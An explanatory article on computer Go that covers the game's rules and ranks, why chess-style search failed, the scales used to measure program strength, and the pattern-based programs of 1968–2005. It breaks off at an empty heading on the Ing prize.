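# The playing strength of computer Go programs, from pattern-based engines to AlphaGo and after

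## Go, its ranks, and why it was hard for computers

Computer Go is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to play Go, a two-player board game that began in China more than 2,500 years ago. Work on it started in the late 1960s. After the chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Go became the next big test for game-playing programs, and few people expected a quick result. That year the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years to beat humans at Go. It took about twenty, and *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) quotes his forecast as a famously wrong prediction.

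### The game

Black and White take turns placing one stone on an empty point, and Black goes first. The points are the 361 intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones don't move once placed, but they can be captured and removed. Each player tries to surround empty points, called territory, with their own stones.

A player captures stones by filling their last liberty. The British Go Association's *How to Play* explains that a liberty is an empty point directly next to a stone along a line, not diagonally. A stone in the open has four liberties, one on the edge has three, and one in the corner has two. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a string and share their liberties, so the whole string is captured together and comes off the board as prisoners.

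Players may not take away their own string's last liberty unless the move captures something. A good deal of the game follows from that ban. If a group encloses two separate empty spaces, which Go players call eyes, the opponent would have to fill both to capture it and cannot legally fill either one first. Such a group is alive for good. A group that cannot make two eyes, and has living enemy stones all round it, is normally dead, even while it still sits on the board. Usually nobody bothers to capture it, and the players simply lift it off at the end. (One more rule, ko, stops two players from capturing and recapturing the same stone forever.)

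The game ends when both players pass. Each player then scores one point for every empty point of territory and one for every prisoner. In the British Go Association's example on a small board, Black has 15 points of territory and one prisoner, and White has 17 points of territory, so White wins 17–16. Black moves first, which is worth about seven points, so White receives compensation, called komi, in an even game. The *Go Rules Comparison Matrix* lists komi as 6.5 points under Japanese and Korean rules and 7.5 under Chinese and American rules. The half point prevents draws.

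Beginners often learn on a 9×9 board with 81 points. Researchers like it too, because games are short and there is much less to search.

### Handicap stones and ranks

Go has an unusually direct way to measure the difference in strength between two players. The weaker player takes Black and places handicap stones, by custom up to nine, on the board before White's first move. If the two players win about equally often with four handicap stones, the gap between them is four stones.

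Amateur ranks use the same unit. Kyu numbers fall as a player improves, 1 dan comes after 1 kyu, and dan numbers then rise. Adjacent ranks are about one stone apart. The British Go Association's *Ratings, Grades and Handicaps* uses the example of a 4 dan, who gives three stones to a 1 dan and seven to a 4 kyu. When players are one rank apart, the weaker player just takes Black and White gets no komi.

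The starting rank varies by convention. The British association starts novices at about 35 kyu. KGS, an online server where many programs later earned ranks, starts them at 30 kyu in its *Rating System*. The Japanese Go association, the Nihon Ki-in, has a scale called *Dan and Kyu ranks* that puts anyone who understands that a stone with one liberty left is about to be lost at 25 kyu.

Professionals have a separate scale, also in dan, from 1 to 9. The British Go Association equates a 1 dan professional with a 7 dan amateur, typically the top amateur grade, and a 9 dan professional with a hypothetical 9 dan amateur. The nine professional ranks therefore span about two stones, or a quarter of a stone per step. Other estimates are slightly higher, up to a third of a stone per step. A 5 dan professional is thus far stronger than a 5 dan amateur. The table converts these equivalences into handicaps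 against a new professional.

| Player | Typical rank | Stones needed against a 1 dan professional |
|---|---|---|
| Novice who has just learned the rules | 30 kyu | 36 |
| Casual player | 15 kyu | 21 |
| Club player | 5 kyu | 11 |
| Strong amateur | 5 dan | 2 |
| Top amateur | 7 dan | 0 |
| Top professional | 9 dan professional | gives about 2 |

Handicaps of more than nine stones are largely theoretical, since hardly anyone plays with them, but they help show how far apart the ranks are. A program that improves from novice to club player has gained 25 stones, while the difference between a strong amateur and the top of the professional scale is about four. These figures don't apply directly to the 9×9 board, where one handicap stone makes up for about six ranks.

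### Looking ahead and judging positions

A program for a game like chess looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then judges the positions where the search stops. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, calls this the search-eval architecture and traces it to Claude Shannon and Alan Turing around 1950. A program that could follow every line of play to the end of the game would need only the rules, not judgement. Chess has about 10⁴⁷ possible positions, so in practice the search has to stop early, and an evaluation function has to assign a number to each position where it stops.

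The basic way to combine the two is minimax. At the program's own turns it takes the move with the highest value, at the opponent's turns it assumes the reply with the lowest, and the values pass back up to the position on the board. With 35 legal moves per turn, each further move ahead multiplies the work by 35. ("Move" here means one turn by one player.)

Alpha-beta search gets the same answer with much less work. In Plaat's small example, the program chooses between two moves, each with two replies. The replies to the first move lead to positions worth 3 and 6. The opponent would pick the 3, so the first move is worth 3. The program then tries the second move and finds that one reply leads to a position worth 2. It can skip the last position, because the opponent can already hold the second move to 2 or less and the first move guarantees 3.

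On a large tree, these cut-offs can save most of the work. In the best case, alpha-beta examines about twice the square root of the number of final positions that minimax would examine, so a program can look nearly twice as far ahead for the same effort. This requires trying the best move first at every turn, because a strong first move makes the others easy to dismiss; with bad ordering, alpha-beta saves nothing. Good chess programs come close to the best case. According to Plaat, the first move they try is the best one in more than 90% of positions, largely because they run shallow searches first and use the results to order the moves for deeper ones.

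Judging positions was also tractable in chess. A typical evaluation function adds up weighted features of the position: material (a queen counts for much more than a pawn), the number of available moves, king safety and control of the centre. Material matters most, and a computer can count it almost instantly. The total is crude and goes badly wrong in the middle of an exchange of pieces, but searching a few more moves usually fixes this. Deep Blue used this design on a very large scale, with 480 special-purpose chips evaluating 200 million positions a second.

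### Why the chess method failed in Go

The usual first explanation for Go's difficulty is the number of possible moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, puts the branching factor, or number of legal moves per turn, at about 35 in chess and about 250 in Go. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering about 1.5 million positions (35⁴) in chess and 3.9 billion (250⁴) in Go, some 2,600 times as many. Even after one move by each side, chess allows 400 positions and Go about 130,000.

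Alpha-beta helps in Go as well, at least on paper.

| Moves ahead | Chess, every line | Chess, alpha-beta at its best | Go, every line | Go, alpha-beta at its best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 | 62,500 | 499 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 | 3.9 billion | 124,999 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 7.8 billion |

At Deep Blue's speed, a machine could evaluate 36 billion positions in three minutes, which is about the average time for a move in a chess tournament. With perfect move ordering, that is enough to look twelve moves ahead in chess and eight in Go. Searching a third less deeply weakens a program, but it hardly seems enough to explain why Go programs that used the chess design never got beyond amateur level.

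Other games suggest the same thing. Shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, has 80 to 90 moves per turn, and alpha-beta works there, though "just barely", according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022). Go on a 9×9 board starts with about as many legal moves, 81, yet according to Thompson and colleagues, the first program of 1 dan strength on that board came with a new search method of 2006. Plaat puts backgammon at around 250 moves per turn, as in Go. Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon nevertheless reached world-class play in 1992 with only a simple search, because a neural network judged positions well. The comparison is loose, since backgammon has dice and far fewer possible positions, but a program could evidently cope with many moves per turn if it could tell a good position from a bad one.

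Go programs could not evaluate a position quickly, if at all, because the obvious substitutes for counting material in chess work poorly. All stones are alike, and each player adds one per turn, so the players' stone counts stay level except for captures, which are infrequent between strong players. Counting surrounded points works at the end of the game, when the borders are closed. For most of the game they are open, and who will own an area depends on fights still to be played.

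It also depends on which groups are alive. The British Go Association gives the example of a black string on the edge of the board that gets its two eyes if Black plays at a certain point and is dead if White plays there. The board looks much the same in both cases, but the score is very different, because each dead stone gives the opponent a prisoner plus the empty point underneath. The death of a ten-stone group is therefore worth 20 points, nearly three times the komi, even before counting the space around it. A program can run a small search to settle the status of one group, but a full-size board may hold many groups, some of which depend on each other to survive. A program that works all this out at every position loses the speed that made Deep Blue's method work.

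Go is also harder for computers because a move's effects can take so long to appear. A chess program can get by with a crude evaluation function because big swings, such as the loss of a queen, tend to happen within a few moves, where the search finds them. A stone in Go stays where it is and may matter a hundred moves later on the other side of the board. Plaat points out that no practical search can reach such effects, so the evaluation function has to account for them. Go programs lacked an evaluation function that could do this.

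The two difficulties also make each other worse. Alpha-beta needs good move ordering, which comes from earlier evaluations. Where those evaluations are unreliable, the search performs closer to the "every line" columns of the table. The figure of eight moves in the calculation above is therefore optimistic for Go.

Most accounts, including that of Silver and colleagues, list both causes without ranking them. The evidence from 9×9 Go and backgammon suggests that evaluation is the more basic one. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), an economist's reading of three game programs, tends to support this view. It reports that developers had found workable evaluation functions for chess and shogi, while people had come to think a useful one for Go was impossible, and that most of the advances in Go after 2006 came from better search instead. In 1965, before anyone had written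 a Go program, the mathematician I. J. Good expected Go to be harder for computers than chess because its principles were more qualitative and depended more on judgement.

### The record in outline

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs had passed human beginners by 1987 and reached the top human level in 2017, at least thirty years later. Programs built from hand-written patterns and rules improved slowly. In 2006, Monte Carlo tree search, which judges positions by the results of many fast, partly random games, started a rapid rise. By 2009 the best programs held low dan ranks on KGS, and progress then slowed at strong amateur level. In October 2015 AlphaGo, built by the company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the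 world, 4–1 in March 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017. Plaat recalls that experts had thought such play at least ten years away. But experts can misjudge a trend, so comparing AlphaGo's gain in strength with the yearly gains before it would measure the jump better than their surprise does. AlphaGo also brought new methods and ran on far more computing power than most earlier Go programs, and either could have produced much of the gain.

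## How the strength of Go programs is measured

No single scale covers Go programs that played decades apart and mostly never met, which makes it hard to compare AlphaGo's gain in strength with earlier gains. Researchers piece the record together from handicap games, server ranks and several kinds of Elo rating, and the choice of conversion can double or halve the estimated gap between programs.

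### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess. Each player has a number, and only the difference between two players' numbers matters. If one player's rating is d points higher, that player's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the Elo system, two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated player's chance to 64%, 230 points to 79% and 400 points to 91%. A computer calculates the ratings by finding the values that make the known game results most probable under the Elo formula.

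Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating doesn't change the predicted results of games, so whoever runs a rating list has to set its overall level, usually by assigning a rating to one player, the anchor. GNU Go, a free program that appears on many lists, is rated 1,800 on one and 431 on another, and each number is meaningful only in relation to the other ratings on its list.

The formula also lets ratings predict the results of games that nobody played. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. Each pairing has odds of 4 to 1, which multiply to 16 to 1, so A should beat C about 94% of the time. Labelle (2016), in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, points out that a formula using the bell curve, apparently Elo's original suggestion, gives 95.4%. The disagreement grows with each link in the chain. If C beats a fourth player, D, 80% of the time, A's odds against D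 are 64 to 1 on the usual formula and about 170 to 1 on the bell curve. Large rating gaps between Go programs nearly always come from chains like this one, because when two programs are very unequal, the stronger one wins every direct game.

### Handicap matches against humans

Hardly any ratings exist for the early programs, so their strength has to be judged from matches. Organisers usually gave a large handicap when they matched the winner of a computer tournament against a human of known rank. In *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, Nick Wedd plots the public games he knows of from 1989 onwards in which a leading program played on the full-size board with a handicap below 18 stones.

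Wedd converts each opponent's rank and handicap into one number. He counts each amateur grade as one stone, each professional grade as a third of a stone, and an n-stone handicap as n − ½ stones. On this scale, a 1 dan professional equals a 6⅓ dan amateur, and a 9 dan professional equals a 9 dan amateur.

A handicap is worth half a stone less than its nominal size. An extra move is worth about 14 points, twice the komi, because a player who passes on the first move loses the advantage of going first and gives it to the opponent. Going first without komi, which players call a one-stone handicap, is therefore worth only half a stone. A two-stone handicap is worth one and a half stones, and so on.

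At the end of 1997 Handtalk, then the leading program, played three young Taiwanese who were training to become professionals, in a challenge for the Ing prize. Each gave Handtalk 11 stones, and it won two of the three games. Wedd treats the players as amateur 6 dans. Eleven grades below 6 dan is 6 kyu, so he takes 6 kyu as the level the games tested. Counting the handicap as 10.5 stones would put that level between 5 and 6 kyu. On his graph, Handtalk's two wins make it slightly improbable that the program was 7 kyu or weaker, and its loss makes it slightly improbable that it was 5 kyu or stronger.

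Labelle estimates that one rank is worth 148 Elo points among weaker players on KGS. If that figure holds around 6 kyu, a program one stone weaker than 6 kyu would still have about a one-in-five chance of winning at least two of three games against a 6 kyu opponent.

Wedd lists several weaknesses himself. The humans' ranks come from different national and online systems, which he mostly treats as equal although they differ considerably. The "leading" program at an event may have been a grade or so below the best of its day. The shakiest assumption is probably that a handicap stone is worth the same at every level, because the early results depend on very large handicaps. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, finds these matches hard to interpret for that reason, but there is little other evidence for programs of the 1980s and 1990s. David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces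 of Go, told her that estimates from before programs played on KGS are poor, since programs seldom entered human tournaments and so never earned ratings.

### KGS ranks

On KGS, programs played many games against ordinary human players and got their ranks the same way those players did. KGS's *Rating System Math* gives the chance of winning an even game as 1 / (1 + e^(−kr)), where r is the player's lead in ranks and k sets how much one rank matters. This is the Elo formula in other units. By Labelle's conversion, one rank is worth 148 Elo points between 30 and 5 kyu and 226 points from 2 dan up. A player one rank stronger therefore wins 70% of even games at the lower levels and 79% at the higher ones.

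The server looks for the rank that makes a player's results most probable, given the opponents' ranks. It does the same for every other player and then starts again, since each new rank changes the others. Older games count for less. A player whose only results are a win against a 9 kyu and a loss to a 1 kyu is ranked 5 kyu with a question mark, because the true rank could easily be anywhere from 8 kyu to 2 kyu. Two or three wins and losses in close games usually remove the question mark.

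The anchors are regular human players with stable ranks. After each calculation, the server shifts all ranks together so that the anchors' average matches its intended value. According to KGS's *Anchors*, the list of anchors used to be public, but the people on it began to play fewer rated games and to choose days when they were in good form, so KGS made it secret. When an anchor stops playing or improves, KGS picks a replacement, which may shift everyone's rank slightly. KGS doesn't tie its ranks to European or American ones, so a KGS 5 dan and a European 5 dan need not be equally strong.

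Handicaps are a weak point here too. KGS subtracts one rank from White for every stone, though it concedes that the effect of more than a few stones is probably not linear. In a forum thread, *Oddities in KGS ranking system*, a player calculated that under this rule a 2 dan would beat a 7 dan 50% of the time with five stones and 79% of the time with six, and doubted that a sixth stone could matter so much.

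Even so, Grace found general agreement in the computer Go community that KGS ranks measured programs' strength well. The ranks are based on many games against many people, more than any exhibition match can offer. But a program's operator chose the computer it ran on, and often used a faster one for important tournaments.

### The European scale

The European Go Federation (EGF) rates human tournament players, and few programs ever appeared in its lists, but researchers use its scale to convert programs' ranks into points. Thompson and colleagues infer a program's rank from its opponent and the handicap, much as Wedd does, and then look up the corresponding points in the EGF's table.

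The EGF's *Official ratings system* puts amateur 1 dan at 2,100 points and spaces amateur grades 100 points apart, so 20 kyu is 100 points and 5 dan is 2,500. A 1 dan professional has 2,700 points, the same as an amateur 7 dan. Each further professional grade adds 30 points, up to 2,940 for 9 dan. The EGF calls the professional part provisional.

These look like Elo points but aren't. A lead of 100 EGF points means a different chance of winning at each level. Since 2021 the odds in favour of a player rated r₁ against a player rated r₂ have been

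((3300 − r₂) / (3300 − r₁))⁷

Under the European Go Federation (EGF) rating formula, the odds of a 2 dan beating a 1 dan are (1200/1100)⁷, or 1.84 to 1, a 65% chance. The formula in the EGF's earlier description gave the stronger player a higher chance.

| Weaker player | Chance against an opponent one grade (100 points) stronger, old formula | Elo per grade, old | Chance, since 2021 | Elo per grade, since 2021 |
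|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu | 37.8% | 87 | 44.5% | 39 |
| 1 dan | 26.9% | 174 | 35.2% | 106 |
| 5 dan | 22.3% | 217 | 28.2% | 162 |
| 7 dan | 19.3% | 248 | 21.8% | 222 |

Labelle had argued for a change in this direction in 2016, after comparing the old curve with the EGF's game results and finding that the curve didn't rise steeply enough with strength. Anyone who converts the same old program games into Elo will get different gaps depending on which version of the curve they use. At 1 dan the gaps differ by about 40%.

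Ratings also drift. When a beginner improves and gains points, those points come from established players, whose ratings fall even though they play as well as before. The EGF counters this by adding a small bonus after each game, which is larger for weaker players.

### A server for programs only

On the Computer Go Server (CGOS), programs play only against other programs. A programmer connects a program, and the server automatically pairs it with opponents and rates it based on the results. This is convenient for testing a new version overnight.

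The CGOS server anchors its ratings to GNU Go, whose rating is fixed at 1,800. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) plots the highest rating on the server over the years, but the line has breaks. CGOS stopped between 2012 and 2015, and when it came back, programs had 15 minutes per game on the full-size board instead of 20.

GNU Go is also far too weak to anchor today's programs directly. It loses every game to them, so the results can't show whether a program is 1,000 or 2,000 points stronger. A long chain of intermediate programs therefore links the top ratings to GNU Go, and an error anywhere in the chain shifts every rating above it.

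In January 2021, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, reported in *CGOS rating has drifted a lot* (Coulom, 2021) that his new version was rated lower than his version from three years before, even though it won almost 100% of its games against that version. He suspected that strong programs had been losing on time to weak ones. In the discussion *CGOS source on github* (2021), another participant recalculated the ratings after merging two Crazy Stone entries, rated 4,065 and 3,618. The merged entry came out at 3,778 points, which put the new version 273 points ahead, but a lead of that size predicts only 83% wins. Coulom replied that the ratings of other old programs had hardly moved, so the merger had fixed nothing, and he blamed the Elo model itself.

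### Whole-History Rating and goratings.org

Most rating systems update both players' ratings after each game and never use that game again. Coulom, in *Whole-History Rating*, shows how this loses information, using the example of two newcomers who play each other many times. Their relative strength is clear, but how they compare with everyone else is unknown. If one of them then does well against established opponents, the other's rating should rise too, but under the usual systems it doesn't change.

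Coulom's method keeps every game and recalculates each player's entire rating history, so a game played today can change the estimate of a player's strength three years ago. To keep ratings stable, it treats large changes over short periods as unlikely. The setting that predicted best allowed a typical drift of about 70 Elo points in a year. He tested the method on 2.3 million even games from KGS, where it picked the winner in 55.8% of them, against 55.1% for the basic Elo method. Both figures are low because KGS matches players of similar strength. The difference between them is small but much larger than chance would explain. The version he tested ignored handicap and komi and assumed that beginners and experts improve at the same pace.

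Coulom also founded goratings.org, which publishes unofficial Elo ratings of professional players based on their games against one another. These are real Elo points, unlike the EGF's. The site helps measure programs mainly by rating the professionals they played, and it does not rate amateurs.

### DeepMind's scale

AlphaGo's developers built their own list by joining the two worlds. Silver and colleagues ran a tournament among versions of AlphaGo and five other programs, with at most five seconds per move, and anchored the result to Fan Hui's rating of 2,908, which they took from goratings.org. Crazy Stone came out at 1,929, its rival Zen at 1,888, the open-source program Pachi at 1,298 and GNU Go at 431. They rated the programs with Bayeselo, an earlier program of Coulom's that assumes constant strength, which is reasonable for software. (Their paper prints the win formula with e where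 the usual one has 10. Taken literally, that would make a 230-point lead worth 64%, but the 79% they state fits the usual formula.)

Only ten games link the ratings to human players, all between Fan Hui and the version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines. AlphaGo won the five-game match 5–0 and five faster, informal games 3–2. Its eight wins out of ten agree well with the 232-point gap in the final ratings, which predicts 79%. But ten games against one player are weak evidence of how other professionals would have done, and Silver and colleagues ignored the difference in thinking time.

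### Hardware and thinking time

A rating on any scale applies to a program running on a particular computer with a particular time limit. In Wedd's data, the programs at one November 2014 event ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors for its October 2015 match. In DeepMind's own tests, the single-machine AlphaGo was rated 2,890 with eight graphics processors and 2,181 with one. The difference is 709 points, or about three KGS ranks, at the same time per move.

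Time limits also affect human players. The EGF leaves out games of less than 30 minutes because their results are less consistent. A person with a few seconds per move blunders more than a program does, so a program that ranks well in fast online games may do worse against the same people in a slow tournament.

### Closed pools and self-play

Ratings from a pool of programs that play few humans can be consistent with one another and still misstate the programs' strength against humans. The most extreme case is KataGo, a strong program whose volunteers rate hundreds of its networks against one another. In a discussion of the article *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (2026), one contributor cited a provisional rating of 14,156 for a recent network, and another found a rating of 3,851 for the best human on a different site. The two ratings can't be compared, as the first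 contributor then agreed, because KataGo's ratings relate only to other KataGo networks. On a single scale, they would imply that the human wins about one game in 6 × 10²⁵.

Self-play inflates the differences on such scales further. A program that trains against itself gets a lot of practice at punishing its earlier versions' mistakes, so it beats those versions more often than its general improvement would justify. These extra wins raise its Elo rating, and the excess accumulates over many generations. Researchers usually limit this by including games against outside opponents in the calculation, as DeepMind did in its later work by adding the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol.

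Three successive versions of AlphaGo each beat the one before while giving it three stones. David Silver, who led the project, warned against applying this to humans, since AlphaGo was "specially good at defeating weaker versions of itself". His answer is quoted in the forum thread *AlphaGo second paper released* (2017), where a contributor put the real gap between the first two versions at two stones.

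The 2016 ratings may show a trace of the same problem. With four handicap stones, Crazy Stone was rated 2,526, which is 364 points below the single-machine AlphaGo and implies that AlphaGo should win 89% of these games. AlphaGo actually won 77%, which corresponds to a lead of 210 points. Crazy Stone's rating also depended on its games against weaker variants of AlphaGo, so errors in the spacing of the variants' ratings could have affected it, but one mismatch doesn't prove that they did.

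### What a stone is worth in Elo

A stone is worth more Elo points between strong players than between weak ones. An extra stone is worth about 14 points on the board. Beginners lose groups worth far more than that several times in a game, so a 14-point lead often makes no difference. Professionals make smaller mistakes and can usually keep such a lead. A perfect player would never lose from a winning position, so at that level one stone could be worth an infinite number of Elo points. Coulom wrote in the thread *Whole History Rating open source implementation* (2012) that he had noticed the effect in early experiments with his rating method.

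Labelle collected estimates from many places.

| Source | Players | Elo per stone |
|---|---|---|
| Pandanet, another Go server | typically about 4 kyu | about 50 |
| KGS | 30 to 5 kyu | 148 |
| KGS | 2 dan and above | 226 |
| DeepMind's handicap games | KGS 2 to 6 dan | 153 |
| DeepMind's handicap games | KGS 6 to 10 dan | 187 |
| American Go Association | all levels | about 270 |
| Komi statistics | professionals | 302 |

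DeepMind's handicap games are the most direct evidence about programs. Pachi's rating rose from 1,298 to 1,756 when it received four stones. Because White kept the komi, the four stones amounted to only three free moves, so each free move was worth about 153 points. The figures for the stronger Crazy Stone and Zen are 199 and 175, an average of 187. The professional figure is much more speculative. It is based on a finding that one point of komi changes the result of 3.1% of games, which is equivalent to about 22 Elo points. Labelle multiplies this by 14, and himself calls the result a bold extrapolation.

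A stone is clearly worth more Elo points between stronger players, but the sources disagree about its value at a given level. Around 3 dan, KGS's formula gives 226 points per stone and DeepMind's games give 153. Because the value rises with strength, a program that gained the same number of Elo points every year would appear to slow down when measured in stones. A gain of 1,000 Elo points is nearly seven stones at 148 points per stone and just over three at 302.

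### One gap on several scales

In the years before AlphaGo, the gap that programs still had to close was about that between an amateur 5 dan and a top professional. Wedd's method puts this gap at four stones, since he equates a 9 dan professional with an amateur 9 dan. The EGF rates the amateur at 2,500 points and the professional at 2,940, a difference of 4.4 grades. A 440-point difference in Elo would give the amateur a 7% chance of winning a game, but the EGF's formula gives less than half a percent.

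DeepMind's list has no 5 dan program. Linear interpolation between Pachi, which had reached 2 dan on KGS, and Crazy Stone and Zen, which had reached 6 dan, gives a 5 dan about 1,760 points. The best humans had about 3,600 on the same scale, according to the forum thread *AlphaZero paper published in journal*.

| Scale | Gap in stones | Gap in Elo | The amateur wins one game in |
|---|---|---|---|
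| Wedd's four stones, at KGS's 226 Elo each | 4 | 904 | 180 |
| EGF, formula since 2021 | 4.4 | 971 | 270 |
| DeepMind's list and goratings.org | 8 (at 230 Elo each) | about 1,840 | 40,000 |

The rating gap is nearly the same on the KGS and European Go Federation (EGF) scales. The EGF's 2021 change of formula makes little difference here, since the old formula gives a gap of 955 points. The gap is twice as large on DeepMind's scale.

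DeepMind's scale and the EGF's formula differ mostly below professional level. They roughly agree on the gap from Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional, to the top, which is about 700 points on DeepMind's scale and about 560 by the EGF's formula. But DeepMind's scale puts 979 points between Crazy Stone and Fan Hui, while the EGF's formula puts only 250 between an amateur 6 dan and a 2 dan professional. Fan Hui never played Crazy Stone in DeepMind's tournament. Their ratings are linked only through AlphaGo, so any stretching of the scale would show up in this gap.

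Crazy Stone may also have been weaker than its rank suggests. Silver and colleagues list the highest rank each program ever reached on KGS, and they warn that the version there may have differed from the one they tested. If Crazy Stone was weaker, much of the 979 points would be real, and the mistake would be calling the program a 6 dan. Thompson and colleagues have a similar difficulty relating different measures of strength. They convert programs' results with the EGF's scale, where the best professionals have 2,940 points, but in the same passage they compare a later AlphaGo at 5,135 with the human champion Shin Jinseo at 3,800, and those two numbers can only come from a different scale.

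## 1968–2005: programs built from patterns and rules

Until 2006, most people who wrote Go programs tried to encode what human players know. Albert Zobrist usually gets the credit for the first program, although the survey *Computer Go* (Bouzy and Cazenave, 2001) mentions one by D. Lefkovitz from 1960. Zobrist's program was the first to beat a human, who was an absolute beginner.

The program relied mainly on an influence function. Each stone gives a value to the points around it, positive for Black and negative for White, and the value shrinks with distance. The sum of the values at a point shows which player has more influence there. Later programs used the same idea with different formulas. In Go Intellect, a leading program of the 1990s, the value halves with each step. An empty point two steps from a black stone and four steps from a white one gets 1/4 − 1/16 = 3/16, so Black has more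 influence there.

An influence function is fast and gives a rough map of which side controls each area of the board from the opening onwards. But it gives a dead stone as much influence as a live one, so a dead white stone deep inside Black's territory makes part of that territory look like White's. A program has to know which stones are dead to correct the map.

### From groups to patterns

In the 1970s, Bruce Wilcox and Walter Reitman developed Interim.2, the first program to play better than an absolute beginner. It divided the board into zones and reasoned about groups of stones rather than single stones. Mark Boon's Goliath made heavy use of patterns, small arrangements of stones each stored with a good reply. Goliath won the Ing Cup, the main annual tournament for programs, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

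Chen Zhixing's Handtalk won the Ing Cup four times between 1993 and 1997. It was far enough ahead that other people copied it. According to Smart Games, David Fotland's website, the programs that finished first and second in a 1998 tournament in Tokyo lost their places for plagiarising Handtalk. Fotland's own program, The Many Faces of Go, won the Ing Cup that year, and Michael Reiss's Go4++, later called Go++, won it in 1999. GNU Go, first released in 1989, won the 2003 Computer Olympiad and was about as strong as the best programs of this type.

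### How a program chose a move

Most developers of commercial programs kept their methods secret, but Fotland's *Knowledge Representation in The Many Faces of Go* (1993) describes about 30,000 lines of code that he had written part-time over ten years. Both The Many Faces of Go and GNU Go combined stored patterns with fast local searches, though the details differed.

Many Faces first runs a small search on each string to check whether the opponent can capture it. The search counts a string as safe once it has five liberties or two eyes. The program then labels the string captured, threatened or safe.

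The program then works out which strings belong together. Human players think in groups, which are strings that the opponent can't cut apart. If two black strings share two liberties, for example, Black can connect at one when White plays at the other. In less obvious cases, a program can run two local searches, one with each player moving first. If Black connects both times, the strings form one group. If the result depends on who starts, the link is unsettled. Many Faces recognised common shapes and graded each link on a five-step scale from already cut to solidly connected, while Go4++ gave each link a probability.

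Many Faces next estimates how many eyes each enclosed space will yield if its owner moves first, if the opponent moves first, and if the opponent gets two moves in a row. Much of this is textbook knowledge, such as the fact that four empty points in a line are enough for a group to live but four in a square are not. A space that becomes an eye only if its owner moves first counts as half an eye. A group with two such spaces gets one eye in total, whoever starts, because each player settles one of them, so the group still needs a second eye elsewhere.

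Bouzy's program Indigo classifies a group as dead if it has too few eyes, too little room to expand, no friendly group to connect to and no neighbouring enemy group that it could beat in a fight. The program then assigns the dead stones to the opponent and merges them with the surrounding enemy groups. This can change the prospects of nearby groups, so Indigo repeats the check until it finds no more dead groups.

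The program estimates territory only after these steps. Many Faces uses an influence function that takes their results into account, so strong groups radiate more influence than weak ones, and dead stones radiate negative values. Each point gets a number between −1 and +1, depending on how firmly one side controls it, and the sum is the estimated score.

That completes the evaluation of one position. To choose a move, the program also needs candidates, and these come from several move generators:

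- A library of standard corner sequences, called joseki, holds more than 36,000 moves.
- Several hundred patterns cover areas of eight by eight points. Each has conditions attached, such as "this stone must be alive", and a small tree of follow-up moves.
- About 200 rules suggest moves for purposes such as saving a weak group, invading, or extending along the edge.

Some rules apply only in certain situations. If Many Faces is more than 40 points ahead, it plays extra moves to secure big captures, and if it is more than 20 points behind, it tries invasions that shouldn't work.

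The program plays out each suggested sequence on an internal board, adds moves until no urgent fight remains, and evaluates the result. It tries urgent attacks and defences first. If one of them looks reasonable, it ignores everything else. Otherwise it picks the sequence with the best score. It evaluates fewer than 100 positions per move, while a chess program on a personal computer of the time examined about 100,000.

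### Why more knowledge helped less and less

Each step depends on the ones before it. If the first search wrongly finds that White can capture a black string, the program may count one eye too few for Black's group. It then treats the group as dead and the white stones around it as safe, and its influence map gives the whole area to White. The program may abandon a healthy group or waste several moves trying to save a hopeless one.

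*Two Representative Computer Go Games* (Müller, 2001) describes a game from August 1998 in which Martin Müller, an amateur 6 dan who had also written a Go program, gave Many Faces 29 stones and still won by six points. Most of the program's moves were quite reasonable, but it spent too many on a corner group it couldn't save. Later it lost a second group with two eye spaces that both looked safe. The program missed that they depended on each other, and Müller found a combination that attacked both. Three months later, Many Faces won the Ing Cup.

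Adding another rule often didn't solve the problem, as the two eye spaces show. A program can count eyes quickly by treating each space separately and adding up the results, but the total is wrong when one white move threatens both spaces. A programmer can write a rule for the arrangement that caused a loss, but there are far too many arrangements to cover this way, and the new rule may also do harm in other positions.

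Rules also interfered with each other. Bouzy and Cazenave warn that a program built around connections can overvalue them and connect all its groups before doing anything else. Each connection may be sensible by itself, but meanwhile the opponent takes the large open areas. Fotland tested changes to Many Faces with about 100 games against itself and 400 problems from a book for beginners. These tests caught many faults, though hardly the kind Müller found.

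Fotland also tried to collect patterns automatically. Many Faces replayed professional games, and whenever the professional's move was not among its candidates, it saved the surrounding stones as a new pattern. This helped much less than he had expected. Many of the moves belonged to fights too large for the eight-by-eight window, or the professional had chosen them by reading far ahead, so the best move for the same local pattern could differ from game to game.

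Programs could be excellent at small enough problems. Thomas Wolf's GoTools solved life-and-death problems at about amateur 5 dan level and found an error in a published collection. But it handled only fully enclosed groups with at most 13 empty points, and groups in real games are seldom fully enclosed.

Games between programs hid some of these weaknesses. In the deciding game of the 1999 Ing Cup, Go4++ beat Goemate, Handtalk's successor, by 13 points. Müller found few big mistakes, but both programs mostly surrounded territory and avoided fights. A program could win tournaments this way without facing the problems it handled worst.

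### The Ing prize

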